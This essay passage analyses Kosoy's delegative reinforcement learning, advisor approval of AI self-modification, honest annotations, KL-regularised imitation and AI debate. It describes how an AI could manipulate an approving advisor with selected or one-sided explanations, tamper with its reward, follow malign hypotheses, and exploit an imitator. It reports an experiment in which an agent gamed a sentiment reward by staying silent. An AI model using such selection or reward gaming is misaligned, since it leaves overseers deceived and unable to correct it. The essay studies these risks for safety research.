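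At the borderline, $\beta=t^{2/3}$, a horizon of 1,000 rounds gives $\beta=100$. The advisor's chance of falling into the trap must then be at most about $4\times10^{-44}$ per decision, but they need to choose earning a reward over earning nothing only 52.5% of the time. At a horizon of a million rounds, the maximum chance of falling into the trap drops to about $10^{-4343}$ per decision, and the required rate of choosing the reward drops to 50.25%. An agent that always delegated to an advisor who only just met these requirements would therefore collect only about half of the available reward.

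Suppose the agent does not know which number belongs to which action, so six environments are possible. It delegates on the order of $t^{2/3}$ rounds, counts the advisor's choices and then always takes the most frequent one. The advisor's preference is so faint that, with a horizon of a million rounds, the agent would need about 160,000 observations to be reasonably sure, or 16% of the horizon. At a billion rounds, the share falls to 1.6%. With a somewhat more rational advisor ($\beta=t$), who picks action 2 over action 1 by 73% to 27%, a few dozen observations are usually enough.

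A comment under the post explains where the exponent 2/3 comes from. Suppose the agent delegates whenever acting alone would lose more than $\beta^{-1}t^{-1/x}$, for some $x$. Over $t$ rounds, it loses up to about $\beta^{-1}t^{1-1/x}$ by acting alone. It also delegates about $t^{2/x}$ times and loses about $\beta^{-1}$ each time, for a total of about $\beta^{-1}t^{2/x}$. The two losses balance at $x=3$, where each is $\beta^{-1}t^{2/3}$, and they tend to zero only if $\beta$ grows faster than $t^{2/3}$.

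Unlike this advisor, people tend to be good at telling useful actions from useless ones, but their rate of fatal mistakes is far above $10^{-44}$ and does not fall as the AI plans further ahead. If an engineer makes a fatal mistake once in a million decisions and the AI delegates 10,000 times, the chance of disaster is about 1%. A longer horizon means more delegations and therefore more risk. The 2019 theorem avoids this problem only by assuming that the advisor never makes a fatal mistake.

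### Tampered rewards and misleading hypotheses

A pump controller whose reward comes from a flow gauge could earn a perfect score by tampering with the gauge. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) calls a state corrupt if the reward signal has been tampered with or the advisor has become unreliable. Each hypothesis specifies which states are corrupt, and before the algorithm runs, the designers replace them all with a single state that has no exit and a reward of 0. Tampering is then a trap like any other, and the regret still shrinks like $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$.

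For example, the agent may not know whether opening the gauge's housing is maintenance or tampering. If any remaining hypothesis counts it as tampering, the agent delegates to its advisor, an engineer, who would never open the housing under that hypothesis. If the engineer opens it, the agent learns that opening it is safe. If the engineer repeatedly leaves it shut, the maintenance hypothesis becomes less probable.

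The agent must start in an uncorrupted state, and from such a state the advisor must never do anything that could lead to corruption. A nearly optimal action that is certain to avoid corruption must always be available, and any two hypotheses must give the same reward in every situation that is uncorrupted under both. Kosoy admits that this is unrealistic for human advisors. Her 2017 post on inverse reinforcement learning required even more of the advisor, who had to behave as if the agent would do the worst possible thing after any corruption. *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL* later replaced that definition with a more general one.

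The proof for the merely sane advisor assumes that the starting state can lead to every other state. This assumption allows traps, because a state may be easy to enter and impossible to leave, as the bad button shows. Michael Cohen objected in a comment that the proof seemed to cover only ergodic environments, in which an agent can always get back to where it was, but the assumption does not require that the agent can get back.

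Kosoy applies the same method to malign hypotheses. A hypothesis might describe an intelligent agent that predicts correctly for years to gain trust, then makes one false prediction that leads to disaster. For example, a true hypothesis and a malign one might make the same predictions for 1,000 days and each have a probability of 50%. Under the malign hypothesis, switching off a pressure alarm on day 1,001 is routine, and the advisor would do it half the time. Under the true hypothesis, it is a trap, and the advisor would never do it. The AI draws the malign hypothesis, which favors switching off the alarm, but it delegates because the two hypotheses disagree. Each time the advisor leaves the alarm on, the odds of the malign hypothesis halve. After seven delegations its probability is below 1%, and with $\eta=0.01$ the AI discards it.

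This protection depends on the AI's list of hypotheses including a true one. A malign hypothesis cannot reliably predict better than the truth, but it can predict better than an approximation. If it gave each day's events just 1% more probability than the best honest approximation did, the approximation's probability would fall from 50% to below 1% in about 460 days. The AI would then discard the approximation, and no remaining hypothesis would contradict the malign one when it made its false prediction. Kosoy's post on inverse reinforcement learning leaves open how much damage an adversary could do by controlling part of the prior.

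### Guarantees from other assumptions

If the advisor must never enter a trap, they must already be able to prevent every catastrophe, which leaves little for an AI to add. Kosoy's *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* (2017) relaxes this requirement by dividing uncorrupted states into safe ones and dangerous ones, where a catastrophe is approaching. The advisor has to be sane only in the safe states and may lose some long-run value in the dangerous ones. In certain limiting cases, the agent averts the catastrophe with probability close to 1, while the advisor alone would fail with probability close to 1. For instance, if a dam has a 0.1% chance of bursting each day, an engineer who needs 3,000 days to find the right repair will be too late 95% of the time, while an AI that finds it in 20 days will be too late 2% of the time.

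Kosoy notes in that post that reaching safety may involve the AI creating other agents and destroying itself, so the theorem can cover an AI that builds a successor. She also notes that the state in her worked example can be seen as a plan that the advisor approves or rejects. That makes the example a version of Paul Christiano's approval-directed agent, a design in which the AI does what its overseer would approve of. This example is the closest her theorems come to the approval step in her proposal.

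In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) rely on the agent's own caution. Their agent selects models of the world, most probable first, until their combined probability exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 95%. It then follows the policy with the best worst-case result across those models. Suppose it gives three models probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, and so selects only the first two. Opening a new valve is worth 0.9 in the first model and 0.1 in the second, while leaving it shut is worth 0.6 in both. The agent leaves it shut, even though opening it has the higher expected value. With a threshold of 85%, it would consider only the first model and open the valve.

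Such an agent would explore very little, so it sometimes defers to a mentor. It randomly draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor, and uses them to estimate what the mentor would achieve. If this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. In the valve example, if the estimate is 0.85 and the margin is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the agent defers 12.5% of the time. It also defers whenever its worst-case value is 0.

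In the long run this agent does at least as well as its mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor tends to zero. It also probably respects precedent. For any event in a class chosen beforehand, even one the designers can't describe, they can make the agent pessimistic enough that, with a probability as high as they like, it will never be the first to cause that event. The mentor may still cause it, and Cohen and Hutter assume almost nothing about the mentor's competence. Their environments need not be finite, but the ideal agent cannot be computed in practice.

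If the event is "the AI rewrites its own planner", the mentor has to make or approve the first rewrite. That rewrite sets a precedent, so the guarantee for this event no longer restricts later ones. The guarantee still covers narrower events that have not yet happened, such as a rewrite that removes the planner's access to its logs.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, define each round's payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs, so a single payoff of 0 makes the whole product 0. They show that in general an algorithm must either query its mentor constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They also give an algorithm whose regret and rate of queries both tend to zero if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the standard sense,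 where mistakes are not fatal. For approving changes to an AI, this suggests that the AI can ask less often only if the advisor's past decisions help predict the next one, which they won't if every change raises a new kind of question.

| Result | Environments | Advisor or mentor | Requests for help | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Countably many hypotheses, general dynamics | Enters traps with a probability that falls extremely fast as the horizon $t$ grows | On the order of $t^{2/3}$ for a finite list | Regret tends to 0 |
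| Kosoy, DRL | Finite list of finite Markov decision processes | Never enters a trap, sometimes acts optimally | On the order of $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$ | Regret on the order of $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ |
| *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* | As for DRL, with safe, dangerous and corrupt states | Sane in safe states, may lose some value in dangerous ones | No separate limit | Near-optimal value in certain limiting cases |
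| Cohen and Hutter | Countably many world-models, general dynamics | Follows any policy from a countable set | Probability per round tends to 0 | Value at least approaches the mentor's; probably causes no unprecedented event of the chosen class |
| Plaut and colleagues | Online learning with irreparable mistakes | Follows a policy from a learnable class | Rate tends to 0 | Regret tends to 0 |

### Accepting a change to the AI

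To apply Kosoy's theorem to her proposal, we can let the state record which version of the AI is running and which change it has suggested. The advisor can accept or decline the change, and the AI can get it accepted only by delegating to the advisor. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced her result in *New paper* (2019), which claims that DRL's general protection from traps also protects the agent from harmful self-modification.

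Almost by definition, no change that a sane advisor accepts is a trap. This part of the argument does not depend on sampling, Bayes' rule or the regret bound.

The theorem helps more with changes that do not look like proposals. An AI could edit a configuration file that its planner reads, or fill its memory with misleading records, and a safeguard on the "accept" command alone would miss both. Step 3 applies to every action, so the AI delegates if the advisor would never edit that file under at least one remaining hypothesis.

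Kosoy's proposal leaves open when the AI could start to accept changes on its own. DRL also suggests an answer, which is that it could do so once every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of accepting the change. With real advisors this would be reckless, because step 3 checks only that the chance is above zero. If an engineer mistakenly accepts a certain kind of bad change one time in fifty, the AI would be allowed to make it every time.

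If the advisor keeps control of every acceptance, the AI can no longer avoid many requests to the advisor. Making a thousand changes takes at least a thousand delegations, and may take far more, because a sane advisor can decline a good change most of the time. An advisor who accepts a good change with probability 0.05 would need to see it twenty times on average. Repeated requests are harmless only if the advisor never accepts a trap.

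Ordinary DRL requires the advisor to have some chance of finding the best action unaided. If a water engineer would never write a better planner, ordinary DRL would never produce one. Kosoy's proposal avoids this problem by letting the AI write the code, so the engineer only has to accept it. But the engineer must then avoid traps in situations that the AI has constructed. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor who could never stumble into a disaster alone, because the actions leading to it are too complex, may still fail to recognise those actions when monitoring an AI.

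The theorems also don't cover the effects that a request may have on the advisor. In the 2019 model, the advisor's policy depends only on the state, and delegating changes nothing except who chooses the action. A real advisor may get tired after many proposals, or come to trust the AI too much after a series of good ones. Kosoy notes that a fixed penalty for each delegation is easy to add, but a penalty accounts for the advisor's time and not for changes in their judgement. The advisor may also take over in the middle of a plan whose reasoning exists only inside the AI. Kosoy accepts that this is a problem and proposes a written diary of reasoning that the AI and the advisor both keep.

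Scale is another obstacle, since a change that takes 1,000 bits to describe has about $10^{301}$ possible forms. The bound does not depend directly on the number of states, but it does depend on the number of hypotheses, $N$, which appears as $N^6$ inside the fourth root. Twenty independent yes-or-no questions about the AI's code give about a million hypotheses, which makes $N^6$ about $10^{36}$. The algorithm also has to go through every hypothesis in every round and needs an optimal policy for each. Finally, it requires the agent to see the full state, but a flaw in a new planner may stay hidden for weeks.

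An advisor can also be mistaken about the world. Kosoy's post on inverse reinforcement learning includes a result for advisors who are uncertain about their environment. If the AI correctly treats their beliefs as calibrated, it does as well as possible, as judged by those beliefs. Kosoy considers this arguably the best one can expect. So if the engineer has good reason to think a planner is safe, the AI may follow the theorem by installing it and still ruin the water supply.

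### Does it add anything to human review?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had written about DRL, doubted that traps were the right focus. He thought an AI was very unlikely to cause an irreversible catastrophe by accident, and worried more about one that deliberately worked against people. Kosoy replied that most deliberate catastrophes can also be seen as results of ignorance. He argued that an AI that hacks its own reward has a wrong model of corruption, and an AI that follows a malign hypothesis has a wrong model of the world, so delegation can correct both.

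Shah answered that this requires starting with the right hypotheses, which seemed to him the main difficulty. He expected many more hypotheses to produce capable behaviour than to produce behaviour that is both capable and safe. Kosoy did not think safety made the choice of hypotheses much harder. In her view, any AI powerful enough to cause or prevent a global catastrophe must already model people in detail, so modelling the advisor adds little difficulty.

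He also asked about an AI that wants to make paperclips and builds a complicated gadget. The advisor does not realise that the gadget is a self-replicating robot that will turn everything into paperclips. Kosoy answered that the advisor would not build something so strange without understanding it, so an AI limited to what the advisor might do could not build it either. This is a good answer for ordinary delegation, but it is weaker for approval, where the AI presents a finished design and the advisor only has to say yes. The advisor might approve an unfamiliar machine that they would never build themselves.

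Shah then asked whether DRL makes the AI any safer than having people review all of its actions, or whether it only reduces the amount of review. Kosoy said that the current version is more or less a way to reduce review, though she has in mind a rather conservative reviewer. She hoped that a later version would instead limit how far the AI's behaviour can depart from the advisor's, so that the AI acts as the advisor would on their "best day". In her proposal for self-modification, the advisor reviews every change, so DRL does not reduce the amount of review for those decisions, and the AI's safety depends on the advisor's willingness to refuse changes they do not understand.

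## Argument: why the explanations are supposed to be honest

An advisor can refuse a change they do not understand only if they notice that they do not understand it. A fluent but misleading annotation can keep them from noticing. To guard against this, Kosoy has the AI sample the annotation from the explanation distribution, which assigns a probability to each explanation the advisor might have written unaided.

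### Four meanings of honesty

Calling an annotation "honest" could promise the advisor any of four things.

- *Accuracy*: every statement in it is true.
- *Faithfulness*: its reasons are the ones that led the AI to propose the change.
- *Completeness*: it omits nothing that would matter to the decision.
- *Non-manipulation*: nobody chose its content or wording to win approval regardless of whether the change deserves it.

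An annotation can have some of these qualities without the others. Without its sentence about skipped inspections, the pump controller's annotation would be accurate but incomplete. Suppose instead that the controller proposed the new planner because its own objective penalises computing time, but the annotation mentions only sudden changes in demand. The annotation may describe the planner fully and accurately while hiding the reason for the proposal. The engineer then misses a useful warning, because a controller penalised for computing time may next propose reading the pressure sensors less often. An accurate annotation can also be manipulative, for instance if it opens with last winter's burst main to make the engineer feel guilty and approve in a hurry.

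Kosoy's sampling rule could prevent manipulation but do little else. If the engineer would overlook the skipped inspections in three drafts out of ten, three in ten sampled annotations will omit them, even if the AI knows about the problem. The rule may also make annotations less faithful, because the AI reports the reasons the engineer would have had for the change, which may differ from its own.

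### Why the AI has to write its reasoning down

The idea for the diary came from a discussion under Kosoy's 2018 essay. Jessica Taylor, a fellow alignment researcher, asked why anyone should assume that the advisor avoids catastrophic actions. She argued that such an advisor would have to understand much of how the AI makes decisions, including its models of the world. Kosoy partly agreed, saying that an advisor who acts sanely when left alone may still fail when working with an AI. The AI acts on its internal reasoning as well as on what it observes, and the advisor cannot see that reasoning.

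Suppose the pump controller half-closes valve 7 on Monday so that a section of pipe will drain before a repair on Thursday. On Tuesday it delegates to the engineer, who sees a half-closed valve and opens it. The engineer might have done exactly the same as the controller on Monday, but would then have remembered why the valve was half-closed.

In theory, the engineer could infer the controller's probable plan from everything it has done, which is why theorists often leave internal reasoning out of their models. Kosoy pointed out that this calculation is intractable. In an extreme case, an AI could pick two large secret primes and publish only their product. The product determines the primes, but nobody can recover them in a reasonable time.

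Her remedy was for the advisor to keep a diary documenting as much of their reasoning as possible. The diary counts as part of the environment, and an AI that imitates the advisor has to keep it too. On Monday the controller would have to write that valve 7 must stay half closed until Thursday, because the engineer would have written it.

Taylor replied that this captured only part of the problem. If the AI is following a plan to build a nuclear reactor and the advisor does not understand reactors, the advisor will not act sanely partway through. The AI could write the plan into the diary first, but she thought this was essentially the same as transparency, the general demand that an AI's reasoning be open to inspection. Kosoy accepted the comparison, but was interested that nobody would have to add transparency by a separate technique. The advisor would not build a reactor without seeing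 an explanation of reactors, so an AI that may do only what the advisor would do could not build one without an explanation either.

Under the DRL algorithm, if the diary is part of the state, building the reactor with an empty diary and building it after twenty pages of reactor physics are two different decisions. The AI may not build it with an empty diary if the advisor does not do so under any hypothesis. Writing is also an action, so the AI may add only pages that the advisor might have written. It can therefore build the reactor only after writing out reasoning that the advisor could have supplied at every step. Kosoy called for a formal analysis of the diary, with the advisor modelled as another learning agent, but did not give one in the essay.

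Kosoy suggests building in a "cheap talk" assumption that writing in the diary has no side effects on the world. An annotation differs from the diary because its purpose is to affect what the advisor does next. Once the AI can predict which texts lead to approval, it has a reason to care which text it submits.

### The argument step by step

Applied to annotations, the case for honesty has five steps.

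1. If the advisor had to explain a proposed change without help, they would write one of many possible texts, some more likely than others.
2. People seldom set out to manipulate themselves, so manipulative texts are rare among these.
3. The AI learns the probabilities by watching the advisor write.
4. It draws one text at random, with the advisor's probabilities, and attaches it to the change.
5. The annotation is therefore no more likely to be manipulative than an explanation that the advisor wrote alone.

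The AI may have a strong interest in approval, but that interest has no influence on a random draw.

Step 2 is plausible, though people do convince themselves of what they want to believe. An engineer who has wanted a faster planner for years may write a persuasive but one-sided case for one. Kosoy's broader theory of human values similarly assumes that a person "left to its own devices" becomes corrupt only at a low rate.

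Her wording leaves step 4 uncertain. She describes sampling from a "space" of explanations, which could mean just the set of texts that the advisor might produce. If the AI only has to stay inside that set, it may pick the most misleading text, however rare. The DRL algorithm's test is no stricter, since it only checks for a probability above zero. The argument for honesty works only if the AI also reproduces the advisor's probabilities.

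Requiring an annotation to explain a change's "safety and merit" can also defeat the purpose of the sampling. Suppose the new planner is dangerous, and a sampled engineer's assessment has a 98% chance of being a warning and a 2% chance of being a mistaken endorsement. A warning doesn't explain why the planner is safe, so the AI might discard warnings and sample again until it gets an endorsement. Every annotation it submitted for the planner would then be mistaken. To prevent this, the AI would have to sample an assessment that may be unfavourable and submit the first one it draws.

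### Drawing one explanation or searching through many

Suppose that one explanation in 10,000 is convincing but wrong. An AI that draws once will attach a bad explanation 0.01% of the time. If it draws 10,000 explanations and submits the most convincing, the chance that the pile contains at least one bad one is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000}\approx 63\%$$

and if bad explanations are more convincing than sound ones, the AI will submit one whenever it finds it. Every text in the pile is still one that the advisor might have written.

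A short derivation limits the damage from this kind of search. Let $P(e)$ be the probability that the advisor would write explanation $e$, and $Q_N(e)$ the probability that the AI submits it after choosing among $N$ independent draws. The AI can submit $e$ only if at least one draw produced it. Each draw does so with probability $P(e)$, and the chance that at least one does is no more than the sum of the $N$ separate chances. Therefore

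$$Q_N(e)\;\le\;1-\big(1-P(e)\big)^N\;\le\;N\,P(e)$$

The same reasoning covers all bad explanations taken together. Whatever criterion the AI uses, picking the best of $N$ explanations makes a bad one at most $N$ times as likely as it is in the advisor's own writing. With $N=100$, a risk of 0.01% becomes at most 1%.

The limit that Kosoy hoped to put on the AI's departures from its advisor is of this general kind. In the 2018 essay she proposed to make the permitted deviation depend on how often the advisor falls into traps. She later told Shah that the measure of deviation should resemble the infinity-Rényi divergence, which is the logarithm of the largest factor by which the AI raises the probability of anything:

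$$D_\infty(Q\,\|\,P)=\ln\max_e\frac{Q(e)}{P(e)}$$

For the best of $N$ draws, the divergence is at most $\ln N$. If the advisor writes bad explanations 0.01% of the time and the designers will tolerate 1%, they can allow a divergence of $\ln 100$, or about 4.6.

The idea builds on quantilization, in which an AI picks at random from, say, the top 1% of actions a trusted source might take, instead of picking the best action it can find. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends this from single actions to whole policies, with an unknown penalty in the reward to represent costs the designers have not specified.

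A limit on selection has to cover the annotation as a whole. Suppose the AI writes twenty sentences, and for each one draws two candidates and keeps the more persuasive. Each choice is between only two candidates, but together the choices can raise the probability of a particular text by a factor of up to $2^{20}$, about a million. The bound then no longer excludes anything. A commenter under *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* worries about repeated quantilization for a similar reason. The commenter thinks quantilization is safe when it amounts to a slightly "lucky" imitation of a human, but that too much of it produces an unaligned AI that picks human-like behaviours to serve its own purposes. According to the comment, Kosoy answered that one version of DRL avoids the problem by relying on the human to estimate expected value.

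An AI can also select among explanations without redrawing any. It might design 10,000 changes, draw one explanation for each, and propose the change with the most convincing explanation. This follows the rule of sampling each explanation once, but the chance that at least one is bad is again 63%. Resubmitting a refused change with a new explanation has much the same effect, except that the advisor does the selecting. A workable rule would therefore have to count the changes and drafts the AI discarded, which the advisor cannot see in the annotation.

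### Every argument in favour and none against

Kosoy conceded in her 2019 exchange with Shah that her defence against manipulation was "insufficient in itself". The AI could list every argument the advisor might have thought of for a position and omit every argument against it.

Suppose there are six points in favour of the new planner and four against, and that each comes to the engineer's mind half the time, independently of the others. The engineer would list all six favourable points and no objections in about one draft in a thousand ($1/2^{10}$). An AI that picks its points one at a time can produce that draft every time, and each point would pass a test of whether the engineer could have written it.

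An AI that sampled the whole text at once would rarely produce such a list, so the concession is most damaging to the weaker reading of the rule, which only requires the AI to write something the advisor might write. But even sampling whole texts offers limited protection, because people who have to explain why a change is safe may well write only the case in favour. If half of the engineer's drafts leave out the objections, half of the samples will too. The engineer may not notice the omission, because someone who would have forgotten the inspections when writing may also forget them when reading.

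Kosoy told Shah that she hoped to strengthen the defence with a method based on debate, which would allow the missing objections to be raised. By 2023 she was describing a different protocol, Physicalist Superimitation, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. She designed it to learn a user's values and act on them.

### When the AI has to learn the distribution

The sums above assume that the AI knows the explanation distribution. In practice it would have to learn one from the advisor's past writing, and the learned version would give some probability to texts that the advisor would never write.

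Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, studied what happens when an AI stays close to a learned model of a trusted policy. Developers of language models often do something like this. They first train a model to imitate human text, then train it further to earn reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the imitator. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence,

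$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_e Q(e)\ln\frac{Q(e)}{P(e)}$$

which is the average, over what the AI does, of the logarithm of how much more likely the AI makes it than the imitator does. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

An AI and an engineer can both be close to an imitator in this sense without the AI being close to the engineer. Suppose the engineer never writes a certain false reassurance, and an otherwise perfect imitator writes it one time in a thousand. The divergence of the engineer from the imitator is only about 0.001 nats, and an AI that copies the imitator exactly has a divergence of 0 from it. But the AI's divergence from the engineer is infinite, because the AI sometimes writes something the engineer never does. Training an imitator normally keeps only the engineer's divergence from the imitator small.

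The paper's main theorem shows how an AI could exploit the difference. One hypothesis about the engineer is that she always writes careful explanations. Another is that she does so only until the first proposal to change the AI's weights, and from then on writes whatever will get a change approved. If nobody has proposed such a change, both hypotheses fit the records equally well. A person would dismiss the second as strange, but an imitator that follows Bayes' rule has no evidence against it and must still give it some probability.

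That probability depends on how long a program it takes to describe the exception. The theorem uses an idealised imitator that considers every computable hypothesis and halves the prior probability for each extra bit of program. The exception adds at most

$$\Delta = K(U)+K(E)+K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big)+d$$

bits, where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes something. $U$ is the AI's goal, $E$ is the event that has never happened before, $v$ is the value the AI is aiming for, $\xi(h)$ is the imitator's probability for the history so far, and $d$ is a small constant. The imitator therefore gives the strange hypothesis at least about $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the normal one. Once the event occurs, the AI can switch to a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward, for a divergence of about $\Delta$ bits. If $\Delta$ were 20, the switch would cost about 14 nats. The AI pays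 this only once, because after a few strange actions the imitator itself predicts more of them.

More examples of the engineer's writing would hardly help. As the history gets longer, the simplest event that has not yet happened takes longer to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions even with enormous datasets. An AI that changes itself would constantly create events that are short to describe but that the advisor has never written about, such as "the first change to the memory system".

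To test whether this happens in a real language model, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an openly available model, played the student and also served as the imitator. After each of the student's replies, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1, depending on how positive another model rated the reply. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), over which the agent could diverge from the imitator by a total of 10 or 20 nats. The results come from three runs with the higher limit and three with the lower, after the researchers discarded a fourth in which the agent had learned too little.

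With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and silence leaves room for many replies. The agent used much of its budget on the first few empty messages, after which Mixtral's own predictions favoured more silence. With 10 nats, the agent did the same with moderate success. A 10-nat budget roughly allows the agent to make something $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." GPT-3.5, used as a judge, preferred the original model's conversations to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as common, even though the divergence per token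 was lower.

This is good evidence that an agent can use a modest budget to push a real imitator into simple behaviour that people rarely show, but weaker evidence for the theorem as a whole. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge they did not verify that near-optimal policies are generally simple, and no computer could run their idealised imitator. The agent's reward also came from a sentiment score, which is very different from persuading an engineer to approve a change.

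Kosoy's argument still holds if the AI draws only once. The AI then submits texts the advisor would never write as often as the imitator produces them, which might be one time in a thousand. If the AI selects among several drafts, the bound of $N$ still holds, but only relative to the imitator. At that rate, there is a 63% chance that 1,000 drafts include at least one text the advisor would never write. A KL budget of 10 nats would permit picking the best of 22,000 drafts.

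Cohen and colleagues propose using an imitator that asks for help. It keeps a set of plausible models of the advisor and gives each text the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one model predicts an endorsement with probability 70% and a warning with 30%, while another predicts 20% and 80%. The imitator endorses 20% of the time, warns 30%, and leaves the other 50% to the advisor. As long as the set includes the true model, the imitator never makes a text more likely than the advisor does, so a limit on divergence from the imitator also limits divergence from the advisor. The designers can raise the probability that the true model stays in the set as high as they want, but the imitator then asks for help more often.

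These requests become rarer over time, in the sense that the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum over an infinite run. But nobody knows a practical way to approximate this imitator. Comparing several trained models might be a start, though the researchers hesitate to recommend that where a mistake could be catastrophic. For an unfamiliar change, plausible models of the advisor would probably disagree, so the imitator would usually ask the advisor to write the explanation. The advisor would then have to explain something the AI had designed.

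### Changes the advisor could never explain

The sampling rule excludes any change whose correct explanation the advisor would never write. Suppose the advisor could easily follow a proof that a new planner is safe, but would never discover it. The explanation distribution gives the proof almost no probability, so the AI cannot offer it.

Elsewhere in the 2018 essay, Kosoy notes that solving a problem is much harder than verifying a solution, and uses this to explain why an AI that learns from demonstrations has trouble outdoing the person it watches. An advisor who approves changes could benefit from the same difference, because reading an explanation is easier than inventing it. The sampling rule gives up much of that benefit to protect against manipulation.

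Allowing more selection would restore some of what was lost, along with the danger. If the engineer would write the right explanation once in a million drafts, picking the best of 100 raises its probability to at most one in 10,000. A million drafts would have a 63% chance of including it. But if one draft in 10,000 is convincing and wrong, the million would also include about a hundred of those, and the sampling rule doesn't make the AI prefer the right one.

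Some changes that nobody fully understands could still pass. An engineer might well write that the new weights did better on 10,000 test problems and that she doesn't know why. The advisor could then decide whether that is enough. A complicated design might also pass if the AI can divide it into parts that the engineer could explain one at a time.

The advisor might also learn to explain more. In the same essay, Kosoy describes a protocol called Learning By Teaching, in which one person advises another who acts, and the AI can take over either role. The person who acts can learn new methods from the AI's advice. An engineer who learned reactor physics this way could later write explanations that she could not have written before, and the AI could then propose changes that depend on them. But she could not have produced those explanations unaided, so the AI would have helped to shape the distribution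 that limits it. Kosoy recognises that some advice could corrupt the person who receives it and do irreversible damage. She proposes that the AI learn from the advisor which kinds of advice are safe.

Cohen and colleagues accept a similar loss of performance in their own method. They expect it to allow somewhat better than human performance without catastrophe, but say they have no way to reach the best possible performance. For an AI that improves itself, the loss would probably grow over time, because an unaided advisor could explain fewer of its useful changes as it became more capable.

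## Argument: debate, dialogue and proof as stronger grounds for approval

A one-sided annotation can get past an engineer who doesn't think of the objections it leaves out. A second AI rewarded for finding faults could raise them. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems to debate each other in front of a human judge. The two systems argue opposite sides in short, alternating statements, and the judge picks a winner. Only one can win, so each does best by exposing the other's errors and omissions.

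Suppose the pump controller submits its new planner with an annotation that omits the skipped inspections. The opponent replies that in most of the 60 cases where the two planners differ, the new one puts off an inspection, and cites one such case. The engineer can look at that case and see the burst pipe on day nine without having to read the code or think of the objection herself.

### What a debate can settle

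A debate can also settle claims too large for the judge to check alone. Suppose the controller claims that none of the 1,048,576 possible schedules beats the one its new planner chose. The engineer would have to score them all to verify this by herself. In a debate, the opponent names one schedule it says is better, and she scores only that schedule and the planner's.

Debate saves even more checking when a claim must hold against every choice an opponent could make. Suppose each day brings one of four levels of demand, and the controller claims that it can keep the city supplied for ten days whatever the demand. With four possible pump orders a day, there are $16^{10}$, or about 1.1 trillion, ways the ten days could go. The debate follows only one of them. Each day the opponent picks the demand and the controller picks the pump order, and at the end the engineer checks whether the city had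 water. A controller that plays perfectly will win against any choice of demand if the claim is true, but will lose to a perfect opponent if it is false.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei stated the general result in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. A judge with limited time who reads a single unopposed argument can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check. When two debaters oppose each other and both argue perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

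Perfect play is hard to achieve, because in the pump example a debater would have to know the right reply in each of those trillion courses of events. The judge must also decide the last step correctly. And if both debaters learned from the same records, and those records don't cover corrosion, neither debater will mention it.

Debate also loses the protection that Kosoy wanted from sampling, since both sides search for whatever text will win. The hope is that the two searches offset each other. If they don't, the opponent may defeat a good planner with a clever but false objection, though here a wrong refusal usually does less harm than a wrong acceptance.

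### Arguments too long to check

Beth Barnes and Christiano described a more technical weakness in 2020, the problem of obfuscated arguments. Suppose the controller supports its planner with an argument of 1,000 necessary steps, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. The opponent may have good reason to doubt the conclusion, but under the rules it must name the faulty step, and a random guess fails 999 times in 1,000. The judge can't reject every long argument, because some are sound.

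In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras replied with a protocol called prover-estimator debate. The prover breaks its claim into steps, and the estimator gives each step a probability of being true. The prover then picks a step and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that step in the same way. The estimator no longer has to find the flaw, because it can give every step 99.9%, and a prover that doesn't know which step is flawed can't show that any of these numbers is wrong. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 1,000 hold is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%, so the judge has no reason to accept the conclusion.

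They prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent, but only for stable arguments, where small changes in the probabilities of the steps barely change the probability of the conclusion. The chain of 1,000 necessary steps is unstable, because lowering each step from 100% to 99.9% lowers the conclusion from 100% to 37%. An average is stable, so if the controller claims that its planner delivers 99% as much water as the old one across 10,000 past problems, the same small doubt about each result moves the average by about a tenth of a percentage point.

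The protocol therefore suits changes backed by many separate pieces of evidence. It is less useful for code, where one wrong line can break the whole program and a correct argument for safety may need every step.

### Asking the advisor questions

Kosoy brought debate into her own work in 2019 with Dialogic Reinforcement Learning, which she then considered the most promising alignment scheme she knew. The AI asks its user questions to learn what the user values and believes, and it aims to do as well as possible by the user's own values and knowledge.

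The AI writes each question in a formal language that can describe the world, the user's values, ways the user might be manipulated, and the question-and-answer process itself. Such questions would be unreadable, so each comes with a natural-language annotation. The user first judges whether the annotation is a fair translation and then answers the question, if she can. Over time the AI and the user build a shared vocabulary, using concepts already explained to define harder ones.

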